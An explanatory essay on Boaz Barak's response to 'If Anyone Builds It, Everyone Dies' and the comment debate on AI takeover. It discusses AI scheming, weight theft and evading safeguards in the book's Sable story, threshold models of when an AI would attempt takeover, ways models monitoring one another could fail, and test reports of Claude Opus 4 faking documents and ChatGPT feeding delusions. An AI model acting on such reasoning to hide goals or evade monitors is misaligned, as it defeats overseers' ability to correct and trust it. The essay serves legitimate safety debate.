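# Boaz Barak's "non-review" of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

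## The book, the post and what they agree on

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that an artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, would kill everyone. On 28 September Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, posted a short response titled "A non-review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'". He accepted that AI could end in catastrophe. His main objection was that AI advances gradually, which gives people many chances to learn from its failures. Yudkowsky and others answered in the comments that even a gradual advance leads to a step nobody can test beforehand.

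Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a superintelligence, as Clara Collier recounts in *More Was Possible*, a hostile review of the book. He soon came to fear superintelligence and turned the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to studying the dangers. Soares joined it in 2014 and is now its president. Both men are pessimistic about alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, in what was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy would be "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve the problem.

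Barak is a theoretical computer scientist who holds a chair at Harvard, where he also teaches a course on AI safety. He wrote a textbook on computational complexity with Sanjeev Arora and works on alignment and safety at OpenAI. He therefore knows the systems first-hand, and he is paid by one of the companies whose research Yudkowsky and Soares want to shut down. In a later comment about whether safety researchers should work at such companies, he called himself "obviously biased". His arguments need to be judged on their merits, as do those of Yudkowsky and Soares, who have spent much of their careers warning of disaster.

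Barak published the post on his own blog, Windows on Theory, and on LessWrong, a forum where Yudkowsky had set out much of his case years earlier. Many LessWrong readers knew the argument better than the book's buyers would. In a copy of Barak's LessWrong profile saved in March 2026, the post has 124 points from readers' votes and 51 comments. Only two of the eighteen posts listed there had scored higher. One commenter who disagreed with him "significantly" thanked him anyway, saying that people with power at AI companies owe the public their views.

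Barak called the post a "non-review" because he had hoped to write a full review, found that he would not have the time, and wrote down quick impressions instead. He warned that they did not cover all of the book's arguments or all of his own views, and referred readers to two earlier essays, "Six Thoughts on AI Safety" and "Machines of Faithful Obedience". His silence on a point therefore does not mean that he concedes it. Some of the fullest statements of his position are in his replies to the comments.

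### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about a machine that nobody has built yet, and do not think any existing AI system could wipe out humanity. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) gives their reasons for expecting such a machine. Some AI companies openly plan to build it and stand to profit if they succeed. AI systems may eventually automate AI research, which would speed up the work. And nothing in physics prevents machines from becoming more intelligent than people.

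The book's argument starts with how engineers make these systems. A programmer who writes ordinary software decides what each part of it does. To make a large language model, the kind of system that runs ChatGPT, engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure, then run a fairly simple procedure that adjusts the numbers as it processes trillions of words. The final numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves, but nobody can predict that behaviour by looking at them. This is why the book calls such systems "grown, not crafted". Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will affect its behaviour.

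Training also produces something like goals. The authors mean only that a system behaves as if it wanted something. The chess program Stockfish, for example, defends its pieces and lays traps as if it wanted to win, whatever may or may not be going on inside it. They argue that a system trained to succeed at hard tasks will steer towards outcomes in the same way, but that its developers can't specify which outcomes. Natural selection favoured humans who survived and had children, but it produced a species that craves ice cream and invented birth control. Similarly, training that rewards helpfulness might produce an AI whose goals coincide with helpfulness only under the conditions of training.

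The authors argue that a superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for people and would not need to hate them to get rid of them. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if such systems do not care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, we tend to die as a side effect. People would lose a fight against a superintelligence because it could think thousands of times faster than they do, copy itself in minutes and draw on sciences they have not discovered. The authors compare this to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.

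Their conclusion applies only to a superintelligence built by "anything remotely like current techniques", on anything like the present understanding of AI, a condition the title leaves out. They see no prospect of better understanding arriving in time, so they want the work to stop everywhere. They propose an international treaty that would put most high-performance AI chips under monitoring and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. Collier reports that nobody could own more than eight of the most powerful graphics processors of 2024 without international monitoring, a low threshold at a time when companies were using tens of thousands to train a leading model.

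Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into two periods, Before and After, to explain why developers could not try, fail and correct themselves as engineers usually do. On page 161, they define Before as the period when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals. After, it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". They define the periods by what AI can do, without reference to dates or to how fast AI improves. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, adds that the danger may come from a set of superintelligences as well as from a single one. Yudkowsky and Soares call the passage from Before to After the central difficulty of alignment, because developers must learn Before and depend on what they learned After.

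A second image, on page 205, shows AI companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Every rung but the top one pays them five times as much. If anyone reaches the top rung, the ladder explodes and everyone dies, but no climber knows which rung that is. (Barak amended his post to make the climbers' ignorance clear after an exchange with a commenter.) The image helps explain why the authors have no faith in voluntary restraint. Every step so far has paid, and a company that stops climbing leaves the money to its competitors, who can still set off the explosion.

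The book also includes a three-chapter story about an AI called Sable. Its makers set it to work on very hard mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, which was unsolved when the book came out. During a sixteen-hour run on 200,000 graphics processors, Sable develops its own aims. It evades its safeguards, steals its own weights and runs a copy that nobody is watching. It gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic with a virus that causes "twelve different kinds of cancer". Later it improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth in power plants and sends probes into space.

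*Resources for Part II* says that the scenario "isn't a prediction" and that many other paths lead to the same place, so it would be unfair to reject the book because one of Sable's tricks looks far-fetched. Kraus's complaint about the humans is better. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful rules, and nobody suspects an AI during years of plague. The story therefore can't show what would happen if some people were alert to the danger, which is where Barak's expectations differ most from the authors'.

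### What Barak grants

In his post, Barak treats the danger from AI as real. He praises Yudkowsky and Soares for saying openly that they believe AI will kill everyone and for asking for the policy that follows, rather than pushing for regulation under a more respectable pretext. He enjoyed the book, though not every parable made sense to him. He agrees with them that humanity has a poor record with new technology, and singles out leaded fuel as an example. He also sees no reason why good intentions or market incentives should make AI safe on their own.

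In the comments he went further, writing that he does not expect alignment to succeed by default, that present methods will not scale to much stronger systems, and that researchers need new ones. When a commenter asked whether AI systems could ever take over, he first replied that AI would far surpass present human abilities in fields such as cybersecurity, but that whether this would be enough to take over the world was a different question. Asked again, he agreed that once AI models are deeply integrated into the world's infrastructure, they could do damage "quite possibly up to an extinction level event" if all of them suddenly acted maliciously together. He said that humanity would have many shots at getting safety right but was "perfectly capable of blowing all its shots". He added that he did not want anyone to come away believing he thinks AI is safe by default.

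He has maintained this view since. In comments shown on a copy of his profile saved in September 2026, Barak wrote that he was not arguing "that misalignment never exists", and warned that nobody can control how harmful the next warning shot will be. A warning shot is a harmful but survivable AI failure that reveals a larger danger. He also judged that no model then in existence could cause human extinction, whether through misalignment or misuse. Yudkowsky and Soares had said much the same about the models of 2025. Barak disagrees with them about how AI would get from such models to superintelligence, and he rejects their proposed near-total ban on AI development.

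### Grown or crafted

Barak complains that the authors think in binaries, such as "grown" versus "crafted". He argues that ordinary software is partly grown too. Microsoft Windows consists of tens of millions of lines of code accumulated over decades. Nobody fully understands it, which is why people still discover "zero-day" vulnerabilities, security holes that Microsoft did not know about. Yet people use Windows, and Microsoft continues to shape it.

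Barak also thinks AI developers have far more control than the book allows. Yudkowsky and Soares liken training to the tricks a nutritionist might use to help a fetus's brain develop. Barak replies that developers have more control over a model than parents have over a child they raise for eighteen years. He argues that hundreds of millions of people use these systems because developers can shape them into useful products. ChatGPT sometimes gives a wrong answer, but in his view it does not stray from its developers' plans as far as a child who becomes an artist when the parents had medical school in mind.

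The comparison with Windows is weaker than it looks. Windows is too large for any one person to understand, but a programmer wrote each part of it for some purpose and another programmer can read it. In a neural network, even a single number is hard to interpret. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast today's models with IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess and whose engineers could have stated the exact meaning of every number in the program.

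They also describe one of the best repairs they have seen anyone make to a language model. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, wanted to know why a small model kept giving 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. They had already recorded which words and sentences most strongly activated each position inside the model, and had trained a second AI to summarise the results in English. Some of the most active positions on the word "bigger" were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. 9.11 does come after 9.9 in a calendar or a Bible. When the researchers suppressed the positions for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky praised the work but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line computer program.

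Developers accept this part of the book's case. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, repeats his colleague Chris Olah's remark that such systems "are grown more than they are built". The Windows comparison still supports the modest and correct point that people can use and improve something they do not fully understand. But they can do so with Windows because a flaw does limited damage before Microsoft fixes it. The comparison cannot settle whether AI developers will always be around to fix the flaw, which is the point in dispute.

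Barak also argues that useful AI products are evidence that developers can control their models' goals. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* distinguishes an AI that is helpful through and through from one with stranger drives that happen to line up with helpfulness in ordinary conditions. Both would make good products, and only unusual conditions would tell them apart. The authors are worried by how models have behaved in such conditions. In tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 faked legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware, though Anthropic believed that the released version behaved roughly like other models already in use. Hours into conversations, ChatGPT has fed the delusions of people on the edge of psychosis, even though it calls such conduct harmful when asked about it in the abstract.

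So commercial success is evidence of control over behaviour in the situations that customers usually create, but it is poor evidence about goals. Barak's own comparison has the same limit, since a child who wants to be an artist may get excellent marks in chemistry until she leaves home.

The bad cases do not prove the authors' theory either. The authors admit that they can only speculate, and that ChatGPT may have goals other than friendliness or may fail to use what it knows late in a long conversation. Collier adds that the motives on display are hardly alien, since flattery keeps users engaged and engagement makes money. Barak says something similar in the comments. When models lie or cheat, he writes, researchers can often trace the habit to a particular feature of training, such as rewards for pleasing users or for passing coding tests. Finding the cause is real progress, but it happens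 after a model has done something its developers did not want, and it gives them control only if it lets them prevent the next case.

The distinction between growing and crafting AI matters less than the space it gets in the book would suggest. Collier points out that Yudkowsky reached the book's conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AI by hand. He argued that an AI's values would shift as it improved itself into a superintelligence. If that is right, careful crafting would not save anyone, but if it is wrong, imperfect control over a grown system might be enough, provided that developers can keep correcting it.

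The main disagreement is therefore about the transition from Before to After, which Yudkowsky and Soares see as sharp and Barak sees as continuous. They also disagree about whether the lessons developers learn from weaker AI systems will still hold for systems strong enough to kill everyone.

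## Barak's case: AI advances gradually, so there are many chances to learn

Barak holds that AI's abilities, uses and failures grow step by step, with no single decisive moment. In 2025 he based this view on AI's record of exponential improvement without sudden breaks, and he thought people should expect its ability to plan and act over long periods to grow in the same way. Gradual growth can still be very fast, since an ability that quadruples every year still passes through every level between weak and strong.

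He also doubts that AI will pass human level at a single moment, because it has a different mix of strengths from a person. Someone who gets a high mark in a difficult exam can usually do related work, but an AI with the same mark often cannot. AI will therefore overtake people in different skills at different times. In a takeover, AI systems would seize enough power that humans could no longer stop or correct them. This would draw on several abilities, including hacking and designing biological weapons, and Barak expects AI to acquire them at different stages. Even within hacking, he expects noticeable gaps between an AI that matches a top human expert of 2025, one that matches a top team and one that matches the most capable state.

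The defenders would have AI too, a point Barak returned to in his July 2026 Windows on Theory essay, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because it makes bugs cheaper to fix and could give even a small hospital the equivalent of a full-time security team. He is less sure about biological weapons. He notes that a much more intelligent player can predict its opponent's strategy and use moves the opponent does not know about, so he wants the defenders to have more computing power than the attackers. That plan is reasonable against criminals and hostile states, but it is less useful if the defenders cannot trust their own AI systems, since more computing power would then strengthen the threat as well.

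Barak expects harms to grow gradually, as abilities do. If safety got worse, he thinks people would see increasingly large accidents long before one could kill everyone. He therefore objects that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents in nuclear reactors and spacecraft but never mention the reactors and spacecraft that worked. He accepts that discussing only the failures would make sense if crossing a single threshold meant "game over", but he sees no sign of such a threshold.

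### From one model to the next

A commenter suggested that Barak hoped to solve problems A, B and C and then apply the lessons to a separate problem D, an AI that tries to take over. Barak replied that the problems form a long series, A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on, and that the lessons from the problems solved so far need only apply to the next one. In his view, nobody has to go directly from stopping a chatbot from giving out a methamphetamine recipe to stopping an AI takeover.

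Barak pictures a matching sequence of models, M_1, M_2 and so on. Each is somewhat more capable than the last, and people give it longer tasks and more independence. No point in the sequence marks the arrival of superintelligence. A model's tendency to act covertly for its own ends may grow, shrink or stay the same from one generation to the next. He expects any change to be continuous, which would let developers observe the tendency well before it becomes fatal.

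This picture is attractive because no single step is very demanding. If a method for making models honest works on M_5, slightly less well on M_6 and worse again on M_7, developers can see the decline and look for a replacement. But this depends on each new problem resembling the earlier ones in the ways that matter. A long run of successes supports that assumption without proving it, and Barak's critics think the assumption fails at the step from Before to After.

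Barak finds the sudden change in the book's own story implausible. He does not believe that an alignment technique could work one day and fail completely after Sable, the story's AI, runs for sixteen hours. When a commenter pointed out that methods often work at small scale and fail at a larger one, he agreed, but said that Sable's run was not an increase in scale. As he reads the story, the run was a minor addition to a model that had already done nearly all its training, and he thinks people would notice if such an addition did wreck the model.

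Barak allows that superintelligence might come from a completely new approach rather than from larger versions of current models. In that case, he argues, it is probably further away, and current models are less risky to develop. A commenter replied that both routes may be open at once and that a breakthrough could come at any time. Barak called this "somewhat of an anti-empirical stance", since no evidence from current models could count against it. His complaint is fair as a point about debate, but being unable to study a breakthrough in advance does not make it less likely.

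### Waiting for a successor

Yudkowsky and Soares fear that an AI might scheme, covertly pursuing its own goals while appearing to do what people ask, until it or a successor was strong enough to win. Barak takes scheming seriously and has co-written a study of it, but he thinks this much patience is unlikely. Model M_n would have to develop covert goals, settle for nothing less than taking over the world, regard the victory of a later model, M_(n+k), as its own, and do nothing suspicious until that model could act. It would also have to pass up smaller gains. On Barak's reading of the book, an AI that already controlled a decent-sized company would keep behaving perfectly so that its successor could take over the world, rather than use the company for its own ends.

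In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI to making a co-worker called Bob the mock dictator of a town before giving him real power over a country. Barak replies that there would be many generations of Bobs. They would start as interns, become junior and then senior staff, manage teams of other Bobs, and perhaps run a real town and then a province. All of them would have to seem perfectly helpful throughout, making mistakes at their other tasks but never at hiding their intentions. Yet Barak observes that current AI systems "are not perfect at anything".

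He also objects that the book treats AI as one entity, when in practice several companies would each be running many copies of different models. Every copy with covert goals would have to judge correctly when to act. If 300 copies each tried to escape and each ran a 1% risk of discovery, developers would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. Barak mentions one exception, an AI that regards discovery as infinitely bad, but such an AI would never try to escape.

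This argument works best against AIs that act rather than wait. Copies of the same model with the same information may all decide to wait, and 300 copies that do nothing wrong are no easier to catch than one. The argument is also stronger when the models come from rival companies, since they would have less reason to share a goal or to trust one another with it. Barak accepts that different systems might collude to some degree, but thinks researchers can measure this and track it over time.

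### Models that check one another

Barak gave a further reason for hope in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026). He wrote that models had arguably passed the point where people could reliably supervise them, but developers could still improve alignment because they could use models to monitor other models. He called this perhaps the most important good news on AI safety so far, but he thought alignment was still improving too slowly to match the rising stakes.

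In the July essay he explained why such monitoring works. Current models are sometimes dishonest or disobedient, he wrote, but their failures stay related to the task, a pattern he calls bounded misalignment. A model asked to do X may follow the letter of the request and ignore its spirit, or pursue X so eagerly that it breaks rules any user would want it to respect. It generally does not pretend to do X while working towards an unrelated goal Z.

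AI companies regularly use one copy of a model to monitor another. In the comments, Barak wrote that a professor would be unwise to let a student supervise his twin brother's exam, but he thinks monitoring works for models because each copy does the job in its own instructions. If one copy has to do X and the other has to report how well the first did X, they don't share a goal. A developer who wants more certainty can add monitors and vary their instructions. If each monitor misses one bad act in five and their mistakes are independent, three monitors will all miss the same act less than 1% of the time. But if the models shared an agenda of their own, even a hundred monitors would be useless, because they would coordinate their reports with the model they were watching.

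Barak names two developments that would undermine this argument. Models might start behaving in ways that only persistent long-term goals could explain, and keep the same goals whether they were working or monitoring. Or companies might stop using many separate copies that each have limited information, and instead deploy a single entity that sees everything and talks to everyone. He wants developers to watch for such goals during training and use, and he thinks deploying a single entity would be a bad idea.

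A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay objected that a failure can be related to the task and still set an AI against its owners. For example, an AI told to maximise profit might take power from them because power helps it make money. Barak replied that he cares about the kind of conflict that would stop models from monitoring one another. He is right that models could still do so in this case, since a monitor with different orders has no stake in the profits. But the commenter is right that bounded misalignment limits an AI's aims without limiting the damage it can do. Barak agrees that it could lead to extremely harmful outcomes. He also says he has neither defined the term precisely nor justified his claim that most current failures are of this kind.

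Even honest monitors often depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reported in *An Alien Mind* that the company could rely on this less and less. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, they are getting better at manipulating that reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Monitoring could therefore become less effective even if neither of the developments Barak warns about occurs.

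### The arithmetic of self-improvement

Barak thinks only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that build better ones in turn, could produce a real break in the trend. A model would have to train a more intelligent successor without human help, and with less computation than its own training took. If training one model took N arithmetic operations, training the next would have to take only c × N, with c less than 1, and so on for each later model.

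In his example, the first model takes 8 months to train and c is 1/2. The next takes 4 months, the one after that takes 2, and the total, 8 + 4 + 2 + ..., approaches 16 months. The process does run away, but it takes more than a year. Barak works out only this case. The general formula for the total is 8/(1 − c) months, which gives very different answers for other values of c:

| c | Months to train each model | Total approaches |
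|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8, 4, 2, 1, ... | 16 months |
| 0.9 | 8, 7.2, 6.5, 5.8, ... | 80 months |
| 1 | 8, 8, 8, 8, ... | no limit |

With c = 0.9, developers would have only two finished models after 16 months. With c = 1, each model could still be better than the last, but a new one would arrive every 8 months indefinitely.

The sum is only a rough guide because it reflects the number of models but not how much each one improves, and an endless series of tiny gains could add up to very little. It also holds only if fewer operations always take less time, but building and testing a model must take some minimum period. If that minimum were one month, the sequence with c = 1/2 would produce four models in 15 months and then one a month.

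In 2025 Barak saw no sign that AI was heading for such a runaway process, largely because of hardware. He describes current AI development as turning electricity into computing power and computing power into intelligence. Getting much more computing power from the same electricity would probably require new chips and data centres, which take time to build. He argues that even the most important ideas for getting more intelligence from the same computing power mostly helped developers use more of their chips' capacity. His example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Such gains run out as developers approach full capacity, and he knew of no evidence that other savings would be large enough to cause a runaway process. He expected AI's help to "maintain the exponential", since companies could not keep increasing their staff at the same rate.

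*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 paper published by the research organisation Forethought, supports part of this. It shows that AI's abilities cannot grow towards infinity by a fixed date unless the time between generations rapidly approaches zero. But the author also warns that self-improvement could bring larger jumps between releases and so remove society's chance to learn from AIs of intermediate power.

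That is a more serious problem for Barak's argument, and it does not require a runaway process. Even with c = 0.9, developers would be producing a new model about every month after 70 months. Abilities might still rise smoothly from M_n to M_(n+1), but people would have only weeks to find out what was wrong with M_n. Gradual progress offers much safety only if people learn at least as fast as the models change.

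Barak's later writing comes closer to this concern. In the July essay he judges *AI 2027* much more realistic than the story of Sable, though he expects warning signs on the way. In that scenario, each AI agent helps build a stronger and potentially less trustworthy one. Barak then replaces the separate agents with Agent(t), a system that changes continuously over time, and supposes that its misalignment follows a differential equation. The rate of change is unlikely to be exactly zero, so he expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink as AI takes over more of the research. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink with investment and good execution, but says this "remains to be seen".

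### Evidence from 2026

In his March essay, Barak wrote that a recent "bending upward" of the capability curve was perhaps already visible, as developers began using AI to speed up their work. In 2025 he had relied on a graph from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. The graph shows the length of task a model can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. Barak put the growth at roughly fourfold a year, or one doubling every six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a doubling time of about four months, or eightfold growth a year. An analysis of METR's 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the growth at about tenfold a year, though its author expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

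The blogger Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, reports that METR examined evidence from inside Anthropic and found AI capabilities advancing twice as fast in 2026 as in the previous year and a half. Spending on more chips could also steepen the curve, but METR attributed almost all of the acceleration to AI's help with research. That means AI's help did more than maintain the existing exponential.

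AI companies now use their models for much of their daily work. Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

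These systems still depend on people. More than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently found. The best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's gains. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a September survey of the published research, concluded that this research did not yet establish reliably accelerating self-improvement.

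Researchers disagree about whether hardware will keep limiting the pace of AI progress. Pachocki agrees with Barak that progress in algorithms has tended to go with access to computing power, but he expects the current pace to continue into recursive self-improvement, and he expects AI to improve the hardware too. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, thought that a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, and that this would probably happen first with a model well short of the most advanced. Paul Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, thinks the feedback from automated research might be strong enough to overcome the limits of computing power. He says algorithms could improve more in the six months after full automation than in the nearly ten years since the transformer. If he is right, Barak's hardware argument fails, though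 he calls the evidence very uncertain.

Several of Barak's statements from 2025 are already out of date. He wrote that AI was "still very far from working autonomously at typical human level", that models needed several more doublings before one could train its successor, and that AI did not seem to be heading for recursive self-improvement. Models have since gone through some of those doublings, and the largest companies are openly working towards the rest. In July 2026 Barak himself cited an OpenAI model that had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. A summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, which he took as proof that models can make and carry out long-term plans. He also thought the result supported his case, because models had become this capable without, as far as he could see, beginning to scheme.

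AI progress has so far sped up without the sudden break that Barak considers unlikely. But the faster AI improves, the less time people have to use their many chances to learn. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in its November 2026 *Technical primer* that automated research could outpace the ability to assess risks and to develop and test safeguards. Automated research also takes place inside AI companies, where fewer people can notice when something goes wrong. Barak has said since 2025 that it would be risky if AI companies faced no competition and used their best models only internally. In July 2026 he added that closed environments create more opportunities for failures to go unnoticed than public release, where millions of users can find them.

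## The reply: the decisive test cannot be run in advance

Yudkowsky replied to Barak that developers can observe their failures and learn from them only before AI is able to kill everyone. After that, "failure kills the observer". He did not dispute gradual progress, but wrote that moving continuously from one stage to the other "does not change the need to generalize across them", meaning that developers must still rely on a method in conditions where nobody has tested it. He complained that some audiences always mistake this for a different claim, such as that AI will improve suddenly or that a single AI will dominate.

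The complaint is fair insofar as Barak spends much of his post arguing against a sudden jump, which the reply does not assume. Even if AI improves smoothly, a dozen companies release competing models and everybody has AI help, there will still be a first time when AI systems could take over if they tried. Until then, developers will have tested their methods only on systems that could not. A commenter compared this to a football team that has trained but never played a match, and asked whether Barak doubted that the match would ever happen. Barak answered that there was no single "Game Day", because models were already in use and doing more all the time. That is true of coding and office work, but those jobs do not give a model a realistic chance to take over.

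### Bob's last promotion

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why making Bob mock dictator of a town would not show how he would rule a country. The townspeople would be watching him, and they could still beat him up or deny him the real job. A dictator of the country could order the army to intimidate parliament. Bob would behave well in the town whether he was honest or just waiting until he controlled the army, so no one could learn from the trial which he was.

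Developers could try to trick an AI into believing that it had a chance to seize power, then train it not to take the chance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI weak enough to fool. The weak AI would see only a description of a fake weapon, whereas a stronger one might build a real weapon and understand it in detail. Researchers with a good enough theory of how AI minds work could in principle reproduce the real temptation in a laboratory. But the theory would be untested on an AI that really could seize power, especially if the AI had since changed or had built successors that worked differently inside. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't think that several superintelligences could safely police one another, since that arrangement would also have to work the first time.

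Barak's answer, the long series of Bobs who rise from intern to ruler, improves on the mock town because each Bob has real power and real temptations. But the last promotion still differs from the others, because a man who already commands the army may succeed in seizing the country, while a mayor who tries goes to prison. A clean record as mayor and governor is therefore good evidence that Bob does not steal from the budget, but weaker evidence about what he would do with the army. How much weaker depends on whether a power-hungry Bob could have resisted every smaller temptation and hidden his intentions for years, which Barak doubts.

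A commenter applied the objection to monitoring. Developers might catch an AI scheming, retrain it, improve their monitors and catch nothing further. The retraining might have worked, or the monitors might have missed one short thought in which the AI decided not to think about takeover until it could win. Only a real opportunity to take over would show which had happened, and if the AI took it, the developers could not improve their monitors and try again.

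Another commenter described the situation as a repeated game that people can lose only once. Even if a company aligns one superintelligence, someone may build a more intelligent one a year later. Developers will have had time to improve their methods, but their earlier success will not protect them if the new system fails. If, for illustration, each generation carried an independent 5% risk of a fatal failure, the risk over ten generations would be about 40%. A long series of models therefore helps only while failures are survivable. After that, each new model adds another chance of a fatal failure, so the risk per model has to fall quickly for the total to stay small.

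### What changes gradually

Several commenters tried to state the problem more exactly. Suppose a model M is too weak to take over, and its goals differ from humanity's by at most a small amount δ. It will do mostly helpful things. A later model M′ is strong enough to take over, and its goals differ by at most δ′. One commenter pointed out that even if alignment methods carried over perfectly, so that δ′ was no larger than δ, M′ might still get rid of people to satisfy its slightly different goals a little better.

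A second commenter replied that this was a separate worry, known as the fragility of value, which is that an error harmless in a weak system may be fatal in a strong one. Yudkowsky's point is about how developers made δ small, which was by training a model, testing it, patching what went wrong and trying again. They cannot do this with M′, so they need a method that will make δ′ small without trial and error. Someone who thinks a powerful AI could safely have slightly wrong goals should still worry, because nobody could check in time that the errors were small.

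The second commenter then asked what would change continuously between Before and After, and answered that it would be probability. It could hardly be the number of attempts, since it is difficult to imagine an AI that kills everyone only if developers fail to align it three times in a row. Each stronger model is somewhat more likely to be the first that can get away with a takeover, but the range of abilities in which an attempt could go either way may be narrow, and a new model might skip it. A smooth change in a cause can have an abrupt effect. For example, multiplying 1 by 0.99 a thousand times gives about 0.00004, while multiplying it by 1.01 a thousand times gives about 21,000.

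Another commenter told Barak that failures were "continuous in probability, not continuous in failure size". Barak expects harms to grow gradually too, but the smooth growth of abilities does not establish that they will. Models could get steadily better at every task while the worst harm any of them caused jumped from deleting a company's files to killing everyone.

### An AI that acts at 23%

The threshold model is the thread's most concrete attempt to show how this could happen. It starts from a remark by the AI safety researcher Nina Panickssery that an AI could be more or less likely to succeed at taking over. Suppose the AI's own estimate of its chances rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act when the estimate reaches 23%. It behaves well for 22 days, then commits fully to a takeover on day 23, and developers get no further chance to test and improve their methods. Developers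 would not know the threshold in advance, or even whether the AI made decisions this way.

An ordinary calculation of expected value can produce such a threshold. If an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued obedience at 23, an attempt becomes worthwhile once it estimates the chance of success at more than 23%. Only that estimate has to change for the AI to go from obeying to attempting a takeover.

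The commenter then imagined a very cautious company that tricks the AI into overrating its chances and adds extra security, so that the AI's estimate is five points too high. The AI acts on day 18, when it believes it has a 23% chance but really has 18%. The company has brought the attempt forward, but has run an 18% risk of losing everything. If it contains the AI, it can experiment on a system it has caught making an attempt. The commenter did not know which experiments would teach the company to make an AI hold back when its chances are above 23%.

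A bigger deception would make the test safer. If the estimate were 20 points too high, the AI would act on day 3, when its real chance was only 3%. But the company would then be studying an AI that was 20 days weaker than the one it was worried about and had fallen for a much larger lie. Yudkowsky and Soares see this weakness in all fake opportunities.

Barak objected that the model assumes an AI that cares only about escaping and taking over. His own study of scheming had already found some tendency in AI systems to pursue covert goals, and he thinks researchers can track that tendency. He also objected that the model includes only one AI, which leaves out his argument about many copies.

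Small changes to the numbers support him. If an AI expected its developers to replace it soon, it might value continued obedience at 10 instead of 23. It would then act once its chance of success reached about 10%, and would fail nine times in ten. A commenter on Yudkowsky's side accepted that this could produce a warning shot, but thought that an AI with a 95% chance of success would still be in a substantially new situation. The model shows that steady progress can lead to a sudden change in behaviour, but it gives no reason to think that real AIs have a single goal, a single threshold and good judgement about both.

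One of Barak's co-authors on the scheming study argued that catching an AI misbehaving does not always lead to correcting it, because people put up with misbehaviour from a model that is useful enough, as they did with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, says that if a model could fully automate AI research, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards. The co-author doubted that anyone could risk releasing a model just below that threshold to look for failures in the real world. Barak's many chances are of little use if developers see the failures and carry on, a danger he acknowledges, or if the next failure is too dangerous to wait for.

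### Schemers that nobody catches

Some people who expect gradual progress still doubt that developers will learn enough from it. One of them, whom Barak addressed as Ryan, was evidently Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control. He broadly agreed with Barak that researchers could study AIs that hide their intentions before such AIs became dangerous, but thought that this could easily go badly. These AIs try to avoid being studied. Researchers may also have very little time if AI speeds up AI research, and they may have few different models to examine because capable ones are expensive.

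In Greenblatt's example, all schemers above an ability level X can hide reliably and are willing to wait for one another, and AIs can collectively take over at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then study only schemers below X, although their methods have to work all the way to Y. The schemers they catch may also differ from the ones they miss. Just below X, a treatment that seems to stop a model from scheming may only have made it slightly better at hiding, which is enough for it to escape detection. Greenblatt called the example relatively pessimistic but "not totally implausible". Barak agreed that scheming and collusion were among the hardest things to study. He still expected useful results, though one of them might be that the problem was getting worse and nobody had a good solution.

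The level X may be less sharp than the example suggests. Another writer has objected to treating "schemer" as a yes-or-no category, since AIs could fall anywhere between almost complete honesty and regular plotting to take over the world. In that case, some AIs well above X would still hide their scheming poorly, and researchers would have more to study.

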